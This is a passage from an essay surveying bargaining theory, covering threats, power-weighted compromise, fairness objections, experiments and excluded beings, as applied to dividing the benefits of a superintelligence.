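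The drawback is that talks fail one time in six, which is unacceptable if failure means extinction. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (Macé, 2024) summarises a more hopeful result by DiGiovanni and colleagues, who found that agents transparent enough to each other have selfish reasons to avoid catastrophic failures. The eventual split may still be unfair even if they avoid catastrophe.

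### People who care how others live

Someone may sincerely want to harm others, rather than threatening harm to gain leverage. They might want an infamous criminal to suffer forever, or want nobody anywhere to have gay sex. Rules that disregard insincere threats don't help against these preferences.

Suppose Iris can live as she likes or conform to her neighbour Jonas's religion. Jonas can live as he likes in either case, but he hates the thought of her living differently. If they fail to agree, everyone dies and both get 0.

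| Outcome | Iris's utility | Jonas's utility | Jonas's utility, ignoring how Iris lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris lives as she likes | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Iris conforms | 6 | 10 | 10 |

Nash's rule makes Iris conform, because 6 × 10 is larger than 10 × 2. The problem gets worse as more people are involved. If millions of people want to hurt the same person, Nash bargaining guarantees that person only an outcome better than death.

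A proposal from a LessWrong discussion tries to prevent this by bargaining twice:

1. The designers set the disagreement point at everyone dying.
2. They adjust each person's utility to remove preferences about what others experience, and find a bargain using the adjusted utilities.
3. They work out how much each person really values that bargain, with all their preferences restored.
4. They bargain again with the real utilities, using the first bargain as the new disagreement point.

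The adjustment works by imagining that everyone else's experiences are exactly as the person would wish. If *x*ᵢ stands for person *i*'s own experiences, *x*₋ᵢ for everyone else's, and *y* for things nobody experiences, then the adjusted utility is

*D*ᵢ*u*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ, *x*₋ᵢ, *y*) = the largest value of *u*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ, *x*′, *y*) for any possible *x*′.

In the first bargain, Jonas's utility is 10 either way, so Iris lives as she likes. The second bargain starts from (10, 2), so Iris no longer has to accept anything below 10. Jonas can still persuade her to conform if he offers her something worth more than 4 to her that lowers his own utility by less than 8. People can also make exchanges. If two people's private worlds each contain something that disgusts the other but hardly matters to its owner, they agree in the second bargain to remove both.

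The adjustment leaves out kind preferences about other people as well as cruel ones. Someone who can't bear the thought of strangers being tortured enters the first bargain as if nobody were being tortured, and may have to give something up in the second to stop it. For a related proposal, Cederborg suggested keeping preferences that express concern for the other person. That rule seems better, though somebody would have to decide what counts as concern.

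Another objection is that a cruel person might want to experience a detailed simulation of their enemy in pain. The adjustment wouldn't prevent this, because it doesn't change people's wishes about their own experiences. The proposal's author hopes that a better theory of what counts as running another person's mind would exclude this, but doesn't have one yet.

Antinatalists could still veto the first bargain, since its disagreement point is extinction. The author suggests a stronger adjustment for them that also ignores their preferences about things nobody experiences. A commenter asks who would decide which people get this treatment. A test for people too willing to let bargaining fail might also catch altruists worried about vast suffering.

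Lying is also a problem. The author would give each person an AI lawyer to bargain for them. But a lawyer could claim that outcomes its client merely dislikes are worse than death, to force the others to drop them. If enough lawyers did this, no acceptable outcome would be left. The commenter who raised this argues that the procedure must therefore carry some chance that everyone dies. The author's other ideas include perfect lie detectors and learning people's values from records made before they had any reason to lie.

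### When threats are carried out

The threats discussed so far only change who gets what. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* warns that carrying out threats could also destroy much of the future's value. In its example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so she can threaten to mistreat a great many of them unless he gives her resources. Whether or not he gives in, he will probably think the world would have been better without her.

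A small amount of harm could outweigh a lot of good. On some moral views, bad things count for more than good things, and terrible things may also take fewer resources to produce than wonderful ones. Suppose a unit of resources used to carry out threats does ten times as much harm as a unit used well does good. If people use 5% of all resources to carry out threats and the rest well, the total value falls from 1 to 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45. At 10%, it falls below zero.

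Forethought compares several kinds of moral view. If people spend even a small but meaningful fraction of resources on carrying out threats, a mostly great future seems likely only on views where value has an upper limit, good and bad things offset each other in a single total, and bad things don't weigh much more than good ones. If people can prevent such threats, trade does much better and fails mainly on views where value keeps rising in proportion to resources.

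Extortion can do damage even if nobody carries out a threat. Forethought suggests that people with the right values may be less willing to threaten others, and so could lose most of their resources to people who are more willing.

Forethought doubts that everyone would agree to a legal system that bans threats, or that such a system would last. Anyone who expects to profit from threats has a reason to refuse, and could use threats to get a weaker law. The essay still concludes that people should try hard to prevent such threats, even if this takes considerable sacrifice. It gives few details, and Forethought says it hasn't looked into the subject deeply. Little has been published on it, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them.

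Baumann proposed a more specific remedy called surrogate goals. A party adopts an extra goal unrelated to what it really values, such as preventing the creation of a harmless object, and responds to threats against this goal as it would to threats against its real goals. An extortionist then has no reason to threaten anything else, and nobody suffers if the extortionist carries out the threat. But the victim still gives up as much as before, so surrogate goals reduce the damage from threats without making them less profitable.

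### Lotteries and equal shares

Under a plain random dictatorship, threats can't change anyone's chance of being drawn. Someone could still try to frighten others into naming a particular outcome, but a secret ballot makes such threats hard to enforce. After the draw, the losers can't make threats and the winner has no need to, but the winner's wishes about how other people live take effect in full.

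If people bargain before the draw, though, someone with no wish to hurt anyone can gain in the same way as Yudkowsky's trolls. Suppose two parties each have a 50% chance of winning one unit. The first pledges that if it wins, it will take nothing and leave the other at −2. Without a deal, the first party can now expect 0 and the second 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5. Nash's rule then gives the first party 0.75. If it could pledge to leave the other at −3, it would get the whole unit. Limits on what the winner may do would remove this threat, if the parties could agree on them without using threats.

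Equal shares don't prevent threats. Owners have no say over anyone else's territory, so Jonas can't make Iris conform, and the result resembles the first stage of the two-stage bargain. But owners can threaten to use their own shares in ways that others want to avoid. Suppose two people own half a unit each, and the first can use 0.1 to do something that the second would give up 0.5 to avoid. Their fallbacks become 0.4 and 0. If they bargain by Nash's rule, the second gives the first 0.2, and they end up with 0.7 and 0.3, the same as when they had no property.

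People who care only about their own surroundings are hard to extort with threats about what happens elsewhere, but those who care about suffering everywhere are easy targets, since any owner could threaten to fill a galaxy with it. A ban on torture would help if somebody could enforce it across galaxies. But it wouldn't cover a threat to build a billion statues that one religion finds blasphemous, and banning everything that anyone hates would leave owners with little freedom. Forbidding people from transferring any of their resources would leave extortionists with less to collect, but it would also prevent most moral trade, including many of the deals that could make compromise worthwhile.

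## Whether bargaining rewards power instead of fairness

A party can profit from its strength without threatening anyone, because Nash's rule gives it better terms if it would do well without a deal. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether such terms can be fair.

### The pianist and the trumpeter

In *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, Braithwaite (1955) used bargaining theory to settle a quarrel between two neighbours. Luke plays the piano, Matthew plays the trumpet, and the wall between them is thin. Their only free time is the same hour each evening. Each would most like to play alone, and his second choice is for the other to play alone. Luke's worst outcome is both playing at once, while Matthew's is silence.

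On a convenient scale, their utilities are:

| Who plays | Luke | Matthew |
|---|---|---|
| Luke alone | 7 | 3 |
| Matthew alone | 4 | 10 |
| Both | 1 | 2 |
| Neither | 2 | 1 |

Braithwaite measures each man's gain relative to the outcome where both play. He puts their utilities on a common scale using his own method, then gives them equal gains. Matthew gets 26 evenings out of every 43 and Luke gets 17. Nash's rule, measured from the same outcome, gives Luke only about 3. Luke gains a lot just by escaping the noise, even if he seldom plays, so giving him more than those 3 evenings would raise his gain by a smaller proportion than it would cut Matthew's.

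Rawls (1971) replies in *A Theory of Justice* that Matthew gets the extra evenings only because he minds the noise less. If Matthew were a drummer who didn't care whether Luke played the violin at the same time, Braithwaite's method would count it as fair for him to drum as often as he liked. Rawls thinks that the method lacks a morally acceptable starting point and that "to each according to his threat advantage" is not a conception of justice. He would have people choose principles as if they didn't know their own talents, wealth or power.

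An equal split would already give Matthew a reason to stop playing over Luke. With half the evenings each, Luke averages 5.5 and Matthew 6.5, far above the 1 and 2 they get when both play. Even never playing again would be slightly better for Matthew than continuing to play over Luke. Since so little would secure his agreement, Braithwaite needs some other argument for giving him extra evenings.

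### Hungry workers

In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare*, Sen (1970) makes a related objection to Nash's solution. When jobs are scarce, workers may accept terrible wages because they would otherwise starve. A bargaining theory might predict those wages correctly, but Sen denies that this makes them desirable.

Under Nash's rule, a worker's need can lower their pay. In one example, an employer and a worker divide the $100 a day that the worker's labour produces. The employer's utility is proportional to the money they receive. The worker's utility is the logarithm of the sum of the wage, any savings and $1, so each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before.

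| Worker's savings | Wage under Nash's rule |
|---|---|
| $0 | $23 |
| $10 | $35 |
| $50 | $43 |

The poorest worker gets the lowest wage. Similarly, when present holdings set the disagreement point, a destitute person gets less of the stock than a comfortable one. A rule designed to help the needy would give the poorest worker the highest wage.

John values Nash's rule because it avoids comparing different people's utilities. Sen's example of the workers shows the drawback of this, since the rule can't take into account that the worker's need is more urgent than the employer's.

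### Clearing coercion from the starting point

In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier (1986) keeps bargaining but tries to correct its starting point. He thinks morality consists of the terms that rational people would accept in a bargain, but he excludes advantages gained by coercion. His test, adapted from John Locke, is that nobody may improve their own position by making another person worse off than that person would have been without them, unless they are avoiding a loss of their own.

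To illustrate the problem, he imagines masters who offer to free their slaves if the slaves will keep serving them willingly. Both sides would gain, because the masters would save the cost of forcing the slaves to work. Suppose the slaves' work produces 100, of which the masters spend 30 on overseers, keep 60 and leave the slaves 10.

| Gains measured from | Masters | Slaves |
|---|---|---|
| Slavery (60 and 10) | 75 | 25 |
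| Living apart (20 each) | 50 | 50 |

The first bargain is a Pareto improvement on slavery. But once the overseers are gone, the former slaves have no reason to keep serving on those terms, which looked sensible only because of the overseers. Gauthier therefore thinks a bargain that starts from coercion is unstable as well as unfair.

His test would change the bargain between two projects racing to build a superintelligence. A project with a 60% chance of winning could not count that chance as its fallback if winning meant taking control away from everybody else. Even if the leader took only distant galaxies that nobody owned, it would leave other people worse off, because without the leader they would presumably have reached those galaxies later.

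The test is hard to apply to what a leading project has. Its chips come from several countries, its training data come from millions of writers, and its government may owe part of its wealth to old conquests. Nobody can work out what each party would own if the others had never existed. Gauthier's bargain also excludes anyone who has nothing to contribute, which is a serious gap if machines do all the work.

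### Agreements that ignore power

Binmore (2005) thinks philosophers like Rawls and Gauthier assume too readily that people will keep their commitments. In *Natural Justice*, he argues that no outside authority can enforce the basic rules of a whole society, since the police and the judges belong to the society too. The rules last only if each party is better off keeping them as long as the others do. Reform also has to begin from present arrangements, however unjust, because the people who benefit from them will block any change that would leave them worse off than resisting it would.

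Binmore keeps Rawls's idea of people bargaining without knowing who they will be. They need a standard for comparing their welfare with other people's, and he argues that they inherit it from their culture. Over time the standard adapts to the balance of power, until the supposedly impartial procedure gives the same result as open bargaining. The procedure still helps in the short run, because people can use the standard they already share to settle a new problem quickly and without a fight.

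This is a plausible and rather bleak account of how fairness norms develop, but it gives less support to Nash's rule as a guide to what people ought to agree on. A deal can be stable at many different splits, as long as each party does better by keeping it than by breaking it. Matthew has a reason to keep to an equal split, and also to several splits that are worse for him.

A superintelligence might also make Binmore's main premise false. If it could enforce an agreement against every party, including its builders, the agreement would not have to keep suiting the powerful. The powerful would still have to accept it at the start, when they could refuse to build the system or build it to serve themselves. So Binmore's argument is strongest before anyone switches the system on.

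### Power as an exponent

Nash's condition of symmetry gives the parties equal weight. Without it, theorists can write a version of the rule that favours one side:

(*u*₁ − *d*₁)^*w*₁ × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)^*w*₂,

where *w*₁ and *w*₂ are positive weights that add up to 1. If the parties are splitting one unit and their utilities equal their shares, each gets its disagreement payoff plus its weight times the surplus. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and nothing to fall back on, they get 0.8 and 0.2.

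The weights can stand for different things. If 60 people share the same values, multiplying their gains together raises the shared gain to the power of 60, so a weight may be a count of people. It may also reflect patience. In a standard model where two people take turns making offers, whoever loses less from delay gets more. If a day's delay reduces a deal's value by 1% for Ana and 3% for Ben, her weight is 0.75. The weights may also measure armies, money or chips. The formula is the same in every case, so it gives no basis for choosing which of these should count.

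Power can also affect the result through the disagreement point, which is what each side expects to get without a deal. Tomasik applies this method to the deep ecologists and animal welfarists who race for control of an AI, and he multiplies their gains without weights. Each side's utility runs from 0 for losing to 100 for winning. If a compromise gives the welfarists *u*, it can give the ecologists at most 100 − *u*²/100. When the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning, the disagreement point is 80 for them and 20 for the welfarists. Tomasik finds that the best compromise gives the ecologists about 88 and the welfarists about 34.

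The two methods can be compared on his curve:

| Where power enters | Evenly matched (welfarists, ecologists) | Ecologists favoured 80 to 20 (welfarists, ecologists) |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement point only | 61, 63 | 33, 89 |
| Exponents only, with gains measured from zero | 58, 67 | 33, 89 |
| Both | 61, 63 | 26, 93 |

(The small difference from Tomasik's figures comes from rounding, since he checks only even numbers.) The first two rows match in the 80-20 case by coincidence. The third row counts the ecologists' strength twice, once in what they would get from a fight and again in the weight given to their gain. Anyone who adds exponents for power to a realistic disagreement point should expect this double counting, which would need a separate justification.

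The welfarists, the weaker side, gain more from Tomasik's compromise than the ecologists do. They gain about 13 over what they could expect from a fight, and the ecologists gain about 9. Bargaining here narrows the gap that fighting would leave, though it doesn't make the two sides equal.

Tomasik accepts that compromise is necessarily weighted by power, although he knows this conflicts with common ideas of fairness. He takes the relevant power to be each side's chance of winning if it fought on, which depends on its prospects as well as its present resources. A small movement that expects to grow therefore has a reason not to settle early. But it could wait too long, as the discount company Groupon did when it turned down a $5.75 billion offer from Google in 2010 and was worth less than that by 2012.

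Leverage can come from sources other than strength. Tomasik imagines one group that wants as many paperclips as possible and another, half as powerful, that wants staples. Dividing resources in proportion to power would give the staple group a third. Suppose that group can make its staples with room for paperclips inside, at no loss to itself. It can then offer to include paperclips in return for more than a third of the resources. This seems less objectionable than getting a larger share through military strength, since the staple group provides something the other side wants.

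### Only parties who can refuse

If a bargain exists to avoid a fight, its members are the parties who could start one or whose help the others need. *Moral Alignment*, a post on the LessWrong forum, proposes that AI should serve all sentient beings instead of human values alone. Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replies that membership of a bargain over extrapolated volition has nothing to do with moral status. He argues that each person would ideally want the machine to follow only their own values, which already include any concern they have for others, and that people share control because they have to cooperate to get the system built.

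This clearly explains why a self-interested party would join, but it proves less about humanity as a whole, because most people could neither build a superintelligence nor stop one. In another LessWrong discussion, a participant asks why those with influence over AI would give bargaining power to anyone else. A government might answer that it needs its citizens' cooperation, and a company that it needs its staff and customers. Neither reason applies to a farmer in a poor country with no AI industry.

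Even a party with some strength may be left out. Tomasik notes that when there are more than two factions, every faction may prefer a proposed deal to fighting alone, but some may do better by breaking away together. Suppose three equal powers agree to take a third each. If any two could safely shut out the other, they could take half each. The excluded power could then offer one of them 60%, and the bargaining might never settle.

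### Two great powers

Forethought considers a case in which both parties can clearly refuse. The United States and China each control 10 units of resources before an intelligence explosion, a period when AI rapidly improves AI. Each has a 50% chance of gaining a decisive lead, which would give it 10,000 units and leave the other with 1. They could instead agree to take 5,000 each.

Suppose each side's utility is the base-10 logarithm of its resources, so that going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000. Winning then has a utility of 4 and losing has a utility of 0. The race has an expected utility of 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2, the same as having 100 units for certain, while the agreement offers fifty times as many units.

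All of this gain comes from the dislike of risk. With linear preferences, the race would be worth 5,000.5 units to each side, slightly more than the split, because the loser keeps one unit. A government that wanted the whole universe for a single purpose might have such preferences, but few governments seem to. A real race would also bring costs and a chance of disaster, which the example leaves out.

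Forethought calculates that both sides prefer an even split to racing as long as the American chance of winning is between about 8% and 92%. For example, a leader with an 80% chance values the race at only about 1,585 units. Nash's rule would still award the leader about 7,850, again far more than it would need to agree, because the weaker side has so much more to lose.

Forethought adds a moral reason for making such deals while the odds are close. They lead to a future in which power is less concentrated, so people can compare two systems, perhaps move between them, and trade. If one ruler controlled everything, nobody could escape their mistakes. But the two powers in the example divide everything between themselves, so the more than six billion people in other countries would depend on the goodwill of one or the other.

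Enforcement is the weakest part of the plan. Once a country is confident that it could take everything, sanctions and a bad reputation won't deter it. Forethought suggests that the two powers could grow in step and punish small breaches before large ones become possible. This works only if each side can see what the other has, no single breach is decisive, and both care enough about the future. They might also agree to stay vulnerable, as the Soviet Union and the United States did when they limited missile defences in 1972. AI systems might hold each country to the terms against its wishes, though they would be largely untested when they were needed. More modest deals could expire after a set period or cover only some resources.

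### What dividing by strength encourages

Equal shares are attractive partly because they discourage people from competing for power before the division. Another LessWrong post objects to dividing the future in proportion to current resources, including control of AI systems, or to what each party could win in a fight. It argues that developers would then try to control more AI and spend less on making it safe. The post's moral objection is that the result would be a catastrophe if the people who received most of the resources didn't do good things with them. Its author would not call an AI that produced this result aligned.

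The post also objects to equal shares for people now alive, because this would make them oligarchs over everyone born later. It leans toward a mixture in which an aligned AI uses most resources wherever they do the most good and sets some aside to reward people in proportion to the good they did beforehand.

One reply points out that rewarding good deeds also creates bad incentives. Suppose you can take charge of an AI project, with a 10% chance of saving the world and a 90% chance of killing everyone. If you stand aside, somebody else has a 15% chance of saving it. A selfish and reckless person who expects a fortune for saving the world will take charge, even though this makes everybody's death more likely. The same person would take charge if the fortune went to whoever had the most power. A low limit on anyone's reward would reduce the temptation in both cases, and equal shares would reduce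 it most.

It is harder to see why developers would believe a promise not to reward power, since they will know that whoever wins may be able to break it. The objection about incentives is therefore strongest when the parties can make binding commitments early, which is also when the great-power deal looks most attractive.

### Would the powerful accept equal weight?

In the discussion of *Moral Alignment*, Habryka accepts that the bargain is about power, but argues that equal weight for every living human is the most natural point of agreement. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people who need to coordinate often settle on the option that stands out, such as meeting at noon instead of at 11:40. Habryka thinks any reasonable allocation is so much better than a fight over world domination that he wouldn't want to quibble over the details. He argues that a more complicated proposal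 gives people more to quarrel about and makes them more likely to race instead.

He gives two further reasons. First, outsiders who want to check the arrangement will look at the AI's instructions, and a simple principle is easier to check than a long list of special terms. Second, he finds it implausible that people would calmly watch a few others take nearly everything, and expects them to panic and race, which could ruin the future for everyone.

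Another commenter is very sceptical that bargainers would give everyone equal weight, because heads of governments and the staff of AI companies would be drastically overrepresented in any real bargain. The commenter knows of no case in which bargainers agreed to weigh everyone in the world equally, and says most democracies don't do so even among their own citizens. The commenter thinks a few powerful people, some of them representing larger groups, are far more likely to agree on an improvised division, and considers equal weight hardly worth discussing as a practical proposal.

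Habryka answers that direct democracies exist and that one person, one vote is surprisingly close to how much of humanity governs itself, so giving everyone equal weight would be a fairly small step. But international bodies are poor evidence for that step. The United Nations gives each country one vote in the General Assembly, regardless of population, and five countries a veto in the Security Council. Votes in the International Monetary Fund depend largely on the size of a country's economy.

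Another participant doubts that democracy will remain a good precedent. The participant argues that governments shared power because they needed productive citizens, and free societies produced more. If machines did the work, rulers would lose that reason to share power. The participant points to China, where many American politicians in the late 1990s expected trade to bring democracy, but the government used new technology to watch its people more closely.

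The sceptic seems right about what a few negotiators would do if left to themselves, but the appeal of a simple rule doesn't depend only on them. One participant argues that people who fear the powerful will take too much need a demand they can all make. If vegans insist on counting animals, religious believers on counting God, and others on counting their ancestors, they will never form a coalition, and the powerful will get their way. Equal weight for living humans could be a useful demand even for people who would privately prefer something else.

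### How people bargain in the laboratory

Experiments give some evidence on whether people use their bargaining advantages as fully as the theory assumes. In *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2013) had pairs of people divide one of two sums of money, the larger four times the smaller. Both people knew each other's fallbacks, which were unequal and changed from round to round. In one version they made simultaneous demands, and in another they could exchange offers freely.

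If people are indifferent to risk, Nash's rule predicts that an extra pound in your own fallback will raise your payoff by 50 pence, and an extra pound in the other person's will lower it by 50 pence. In both versions and with both sums, Anbarci and Feltovich found that payoffs changed in the predicted directions, but by much less than predicted. Ordinary risk aversion couldn't explain this, but some concern about the other person's payoff could.

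How far people use a bargaining advantage also seems to depend on how they got it. In *The Coase Theorem: Some Experimental Tests* (1982), Hoffman and Spitzer tossed a coin to decide which of two people would be in control. That person could take $12 and leave the other with nothing, but the pair could get $14 if they cooperated. Nash's rule predicts $13 for the person in control and $1 for the other. Pairs typically split the money equally, so the winner of the toss got $5 less than they could have taken without cooperating. In *Entitlements, Rights, and Fairness* (1985), Hoffman and Spitzer had people win control in a simple game and told them they had earned it, and those people kept much more.

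AI developers would probably regard their lead as earned, so the second result may better predict how they would behave. Giving $5 to a stranger in the same room is also very different from giving half of the reachable resources to a rival government.

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) tested a different reason why a good fallback may not help much. In *An Outside Option Experiment*, two people took turns proposing how to split a shrinking sum, and one of them could leave and take a fixed amount instead. The table shows two predictions for that person's share of the original sum, ignoring the small advantage from the order of offers.

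| Amount available by walking away | If it sets the disagreement point | If it only sets a minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2/7 of the sum | 64% | 50% |
| 4/7 of the sum | 79% | 57% |

The results fitted the last column better. A person offered half has no reason to leave and take two sevenths instead, so the option to leave gives them no leverage unless it is worth more than half.

If two rival projects expect 0.6 and 0.1 from a race, the leader would get 0.75 when those figures set the disagreement point, but only 0.6 when they set a minimum. The minimum is the better model if the race begins only when somebody chooses to leave the talks. If the projects are already racing while they talk, a breakthrough could end the talks at any moment, so the race works like a disagreement point. Pausing the race during negotiations would therefore weaken the leader's claim to extra resources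 as well as reduce the danger.

Majority voting can even put a party with a good fallback at a disadvantage. *Legislative Bargaining with Heterogeneous Disagreement Values* (Miller, Montero and Vanberg, 2018) shows this for groups that may lose the chance to agree if they reject a proposal. In a simplified version, three parties vote on a single proposal for dividing 100 units. If it fails, one party gets 30 and the others get 10 each. Each party is equally likely to be the proposer, who offers each party whose vote it needs exactly what that party would get if the proposal failed.

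| Voting rule | Average for the party with 30 | Average for each party with 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 46.7 | 26.7 |
| Majority | 30 | 35 |

Under unanimity, every proposer has to offer the strong party 30. Under majority rule, a proposer needs only one other vote and seeks it from the party that will accept the least, so the strong party gets nothing unless it makes the proposal. In their fuller model, Miller and colleagues prove that a better fallback always helps a party under unanimity, while under majority rule it can help up to a point but eventually hurts. Their experiments with groups of three under both rules supported these predictions.

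Voting restrained the strong party in these experiments, but it might not restrain strong countries deciding how to share a superintelligence. The strong party had to accept the vote, whereas a country with its own AI project could leave the negotiations and keep building.

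## What happens to the weak and to those who are not parties

Few people could walk away from negotiations over a superintelligence and build their own, and billions have little else to bargain with. Animals, small children and people not yet born can't negotiate, so an agreement may leave them out. It may also put some parties in charge of places where other beings will live, without giving those beings a say in how they live.

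### A rich person and a poor person

Suppose a rich person and a poor person are dividing $100, and neither gets any of it unless they agree. The rich person values every dollar equally, so their utility is the number of dollars they receive. The poor person needs the first few dollars much more than the later ones, and their utility is the square root of the amount. If the poor person receives *p* dollars, the Nash product is

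(100 − *p*) × √*p*.

The product is largest when *p* is 33.3, so the rich person gets twice as much as the poor one. At an even split, another dollar would raise the rich person's utility by 2% but the poor person's by only 1%. Moving money to the rich person therefore raises the product, until another dollar would raise each person's utility by 1.5%.

A square-root curve also describes someone who dislikes risk, since they value $25 for certain as much as a 50% chance of $100. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, report an earlier general result that Nash's rule puts the more risk-averse person at a disadvantage when people divide something without uncertainty.

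To see why, suppose each person's utility is zero at the disagreement point. At the split that maximizes the product of their utilities, another dollar would raise both utilities by the same percentage. Now suppose one person becomes more averse to risk, so that their utility *u* is replaced by *k*(*u*), where *k* starts at zero and rises more and more slowly. Another dollar now raises their utility by the fraction *k*′(*u*)*u*′/*k*(*u*) instead of *u*′/*u*. The new fraction is smaller because *k* flattens as it rises, so its slope at *u*, *k*′(*u*), is less than its average slope from zero to *u*, *k*(*u*)/*u*. The product therefore rises if some of this person's money goes to the other.

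The theorem requires one person to be more risk-averse than the other at every amount, but real people may be bold about some gambles and timid about others. Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, call the link between risk aversion and weak bargaining "highly fragile" under both Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. In this example, though, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also favours the rich person and gives the poor one about $38.

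Attitudes to gambles matter even when the sum is certain, and one explanation is that negotiations can fail. In Rasmusen's model, each side chooses how tough to be, and toughness increases the risk of a breakdown. The more risk-averse side ends up with a smaller share. This may describe real negotiations well, but a superintelligence that calculated the Nash bargain for everyone would have no talks to break down, so this explanation is no reason for it to pay the poor person less.

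Caution isn't always a disadvantage in other models of negotiation. Osborne studied one in which each side waits for the other to give in, and neither has full information about its opponent. If one side becomes more averse to risk, its opponent may do worse, and people may want to seem more cautious than they are.

### When the agreement itself is risky

Caution can also be an advantage if the agreement might leave someone worse off than no agreement would. Roth and Rothblum point out that a more risk-averse party must then get better terms to compensate for the risk.

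Suppose two parties could run a project that produces $100 if it works. The second party would lose its savings of $25 if the project failed. The first party is indifferent to risk and has nothing to lose. If the second party is averse to risk, its utility is the square root of all the money it ends up with. The table shows how much of the $100 Nash's rule gives the second party if the project works.

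| | Second party indifferent to risk | Second party averse to risk |
|---|---|---|
| The project is certain to work | $50 | $44 |
| It has a one-in-four chance of failing | $54 | $57 |

Building a superintelligence is risky, so a cautious country could reasonably ask for a larger share. But this works only if the country would be safe after refusing. If the others would build the system anyway, the disagreement point (the outcome if no deal is reached) includes the danger too, and the country has much less to bargain with.

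### What each proposal guarantees the weak

Nash's rule never picks a deal that leaves someone with no gain if another deal would benefit everybody, because one zero gain makes the whole product zero, however much the others gain. Maximising the sum doesn't protect weak parties in this way. Treating the rich and poor people's utilities as comparable and maximising their total would give the poor person 25 cents.

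With many parties, this protection becomes very weak. Suppose there are eight billion, and a change of plan would cut one person's gain to a millionth of its former size. The product of everyone's gains still rises if each other person's gain increases by about two parts in a billion. Although Nash's rule can't leave anyone with nothing, it can leave someone with almost nothing in exchange for benefits too small for anyone else to notice.

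The other proposals divide the $100 differently:

| Procedure | What the poor person gets | Sum for certain that is equally good to them |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $50 | $50 |
| Nash's rule, with the lottery as the fallback | $37 | $37 |
| Nash's rule, with nothing as the fallback | $33 | $33 |
| Lottery | A 50% chance of $100 | $25 |

Equal shares are best for the poor person, and an unmodified lottery is worst. The lottery gives both people the same odds, but losing hurts the poor person more than winning helps. Still, the poor person is better off if failed bargaining leads to a lottery than if it leaves them with nothing, because they can then refuse any offer below $25.

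None of these procedures gives the poor person more than half, because justifying a larger share would require comparing the two people's needs. Designers could guarantee everyone a decent minimum before applying any of the three proposals. They would then need to agree only that extreme need matters more than an extra galaxy.

### Beings with no seat

All of this assumes that the poor person is a party to the agreement. Babies and hens can't sign a contract, but Eggers argues in *Applied ethics* that this is no reason to exclude them, because modern contract theorists such as Gauthier have a purely hypothetical agreement in mind.

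Having nothing to offer is a more serious obstacle. Silvers and Stein explain that if people cooperate for mutual advantage, it is hard to see why productive people would choose partners who contribute nothing. Gauthier accepts this consequence and thinks that animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit.

The problem is different for children and for people not yet born. Most children will eventually have something to offer, and until then they usually have parents who care about them. But the adults could give away every star before the children grow up. People born in a thousand years can never repay or punish anyone alive today. Rawls tried to cover them by assuming that the parties to his contract care about their descendants, but this assumption works less well for people who will have no descendants.

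Animals are in a worse position because people often gain more from using them than they could from any agreement with them. According to the lecture notes *Contractualism on animals*, rational agents who chose moral rules out of self-interest, without relying on prior beliefs about what animals are owed, wouldn't agree to give animals basic rights.

Digital minds could be strong or weak. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a law review article, argues that advanced AI systems should have basic private-law rights, such as the right to make contracts and own property, because trade creates great value over time and violence destroys it. This is a good argument for including an AI that could otherwise fight, but it doesn't apply to a digital mind that can suffer and can't help or threaten anyone.

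*AI 2040* proposes deals with misaligned AI systems, meaning those whose goals conflict with people's. A commenter noticed a similar pattern there and asked whether aligned systems would get nothing. One participant replied that an aligned AI already wants what people want, so rewarding it would mostly mean doing what people already want to do. But the participant worried that negotiating only with misaligned systems would create bad incentives, and one of the scenario's authors agreed that aligned systems should get rewards too.

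### Nussbaum's objection

In *Beyond the Social Contract*, Nussbaum (2004) criticises the assumption that people cooperate only for their own advantage. Following Aristotle, she regards people as social animals who share many goals, so each person's goals include the good of others. She thinks the growing inclusion of disabled people in recent years shows that people do aim at justice for its own sake.

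This is decent evidence, but it may not generalize far. Many disabled people campaigned for themselves, and they had relatives who could vote. Farm animals have neither advantage, and many people who love their dogs eat meat from factory farms.

Other philosophers hope to make the contract more inclusive. Francis and Silvers (2005), in *Justice through trust*, examine how the idea of the contract as hostile bargaining has excluded disabled people, and propose trust as a better basis for justice. Cohen (2016), in *Contractarianism and Moral Standing Inegalitarianism*, argues that a contract theory can give human persons equal standing in some respects and require decent treatment for many animals. Beaudry (2021), in *Disability and Contractual Expectations*, however, finds that recent attempts to include people with severe intellectual disabilities don't fully succeed.

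A designer who applies Nash's rule from outside avoids much of this difficulty. The formula requires only a utility and a disagreement payoff for each party, so the designer can include anyone, even those who contribute nothing. Gauthier's problem returns if the designer needs the consent of powerful parties who don't want others included.

### Three ways to include them

One way to include beings that can't bargain for themselves is to appoint a trustee for each. The trustee's choices then matter a great deal. Suppose a trustee for a caged hen must choose her disagreement point, the baseline against which offers are judged. If the baseline is life in the same cage, a slightly larger cage counts as a gain. If it is never having existed, even the larger cage may count as a loss that the trustee should reject. The hen can't say which baseline is right or dismiss a trustee who chooses the wrong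 one.

A designer could instead count these beings as full parties, with the same weight as people. Suppose the hundred people with one stock of resources also have 900 hens. Equal shares would give the hens 90% of the stock, and the trustees who manage it for them would become the most powerful people in the group. Nash bargaining gives a more sensible result. If 1% of the stock would fully satisfy all the hens, they get that 1% and the people get the rest.

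Future beings are harder to count, because the agreement affects who will exist. Nash's rule needs a fixed list of parties, but one plan might lead to a trillion digital minds and another to none. Someone who would never exist without the agreement also has no obvious disagreement payoff. The designer could include every possible person, but the list would be endless, and leaving out people who might not exist would leave almost everyone in the future unrepresented.

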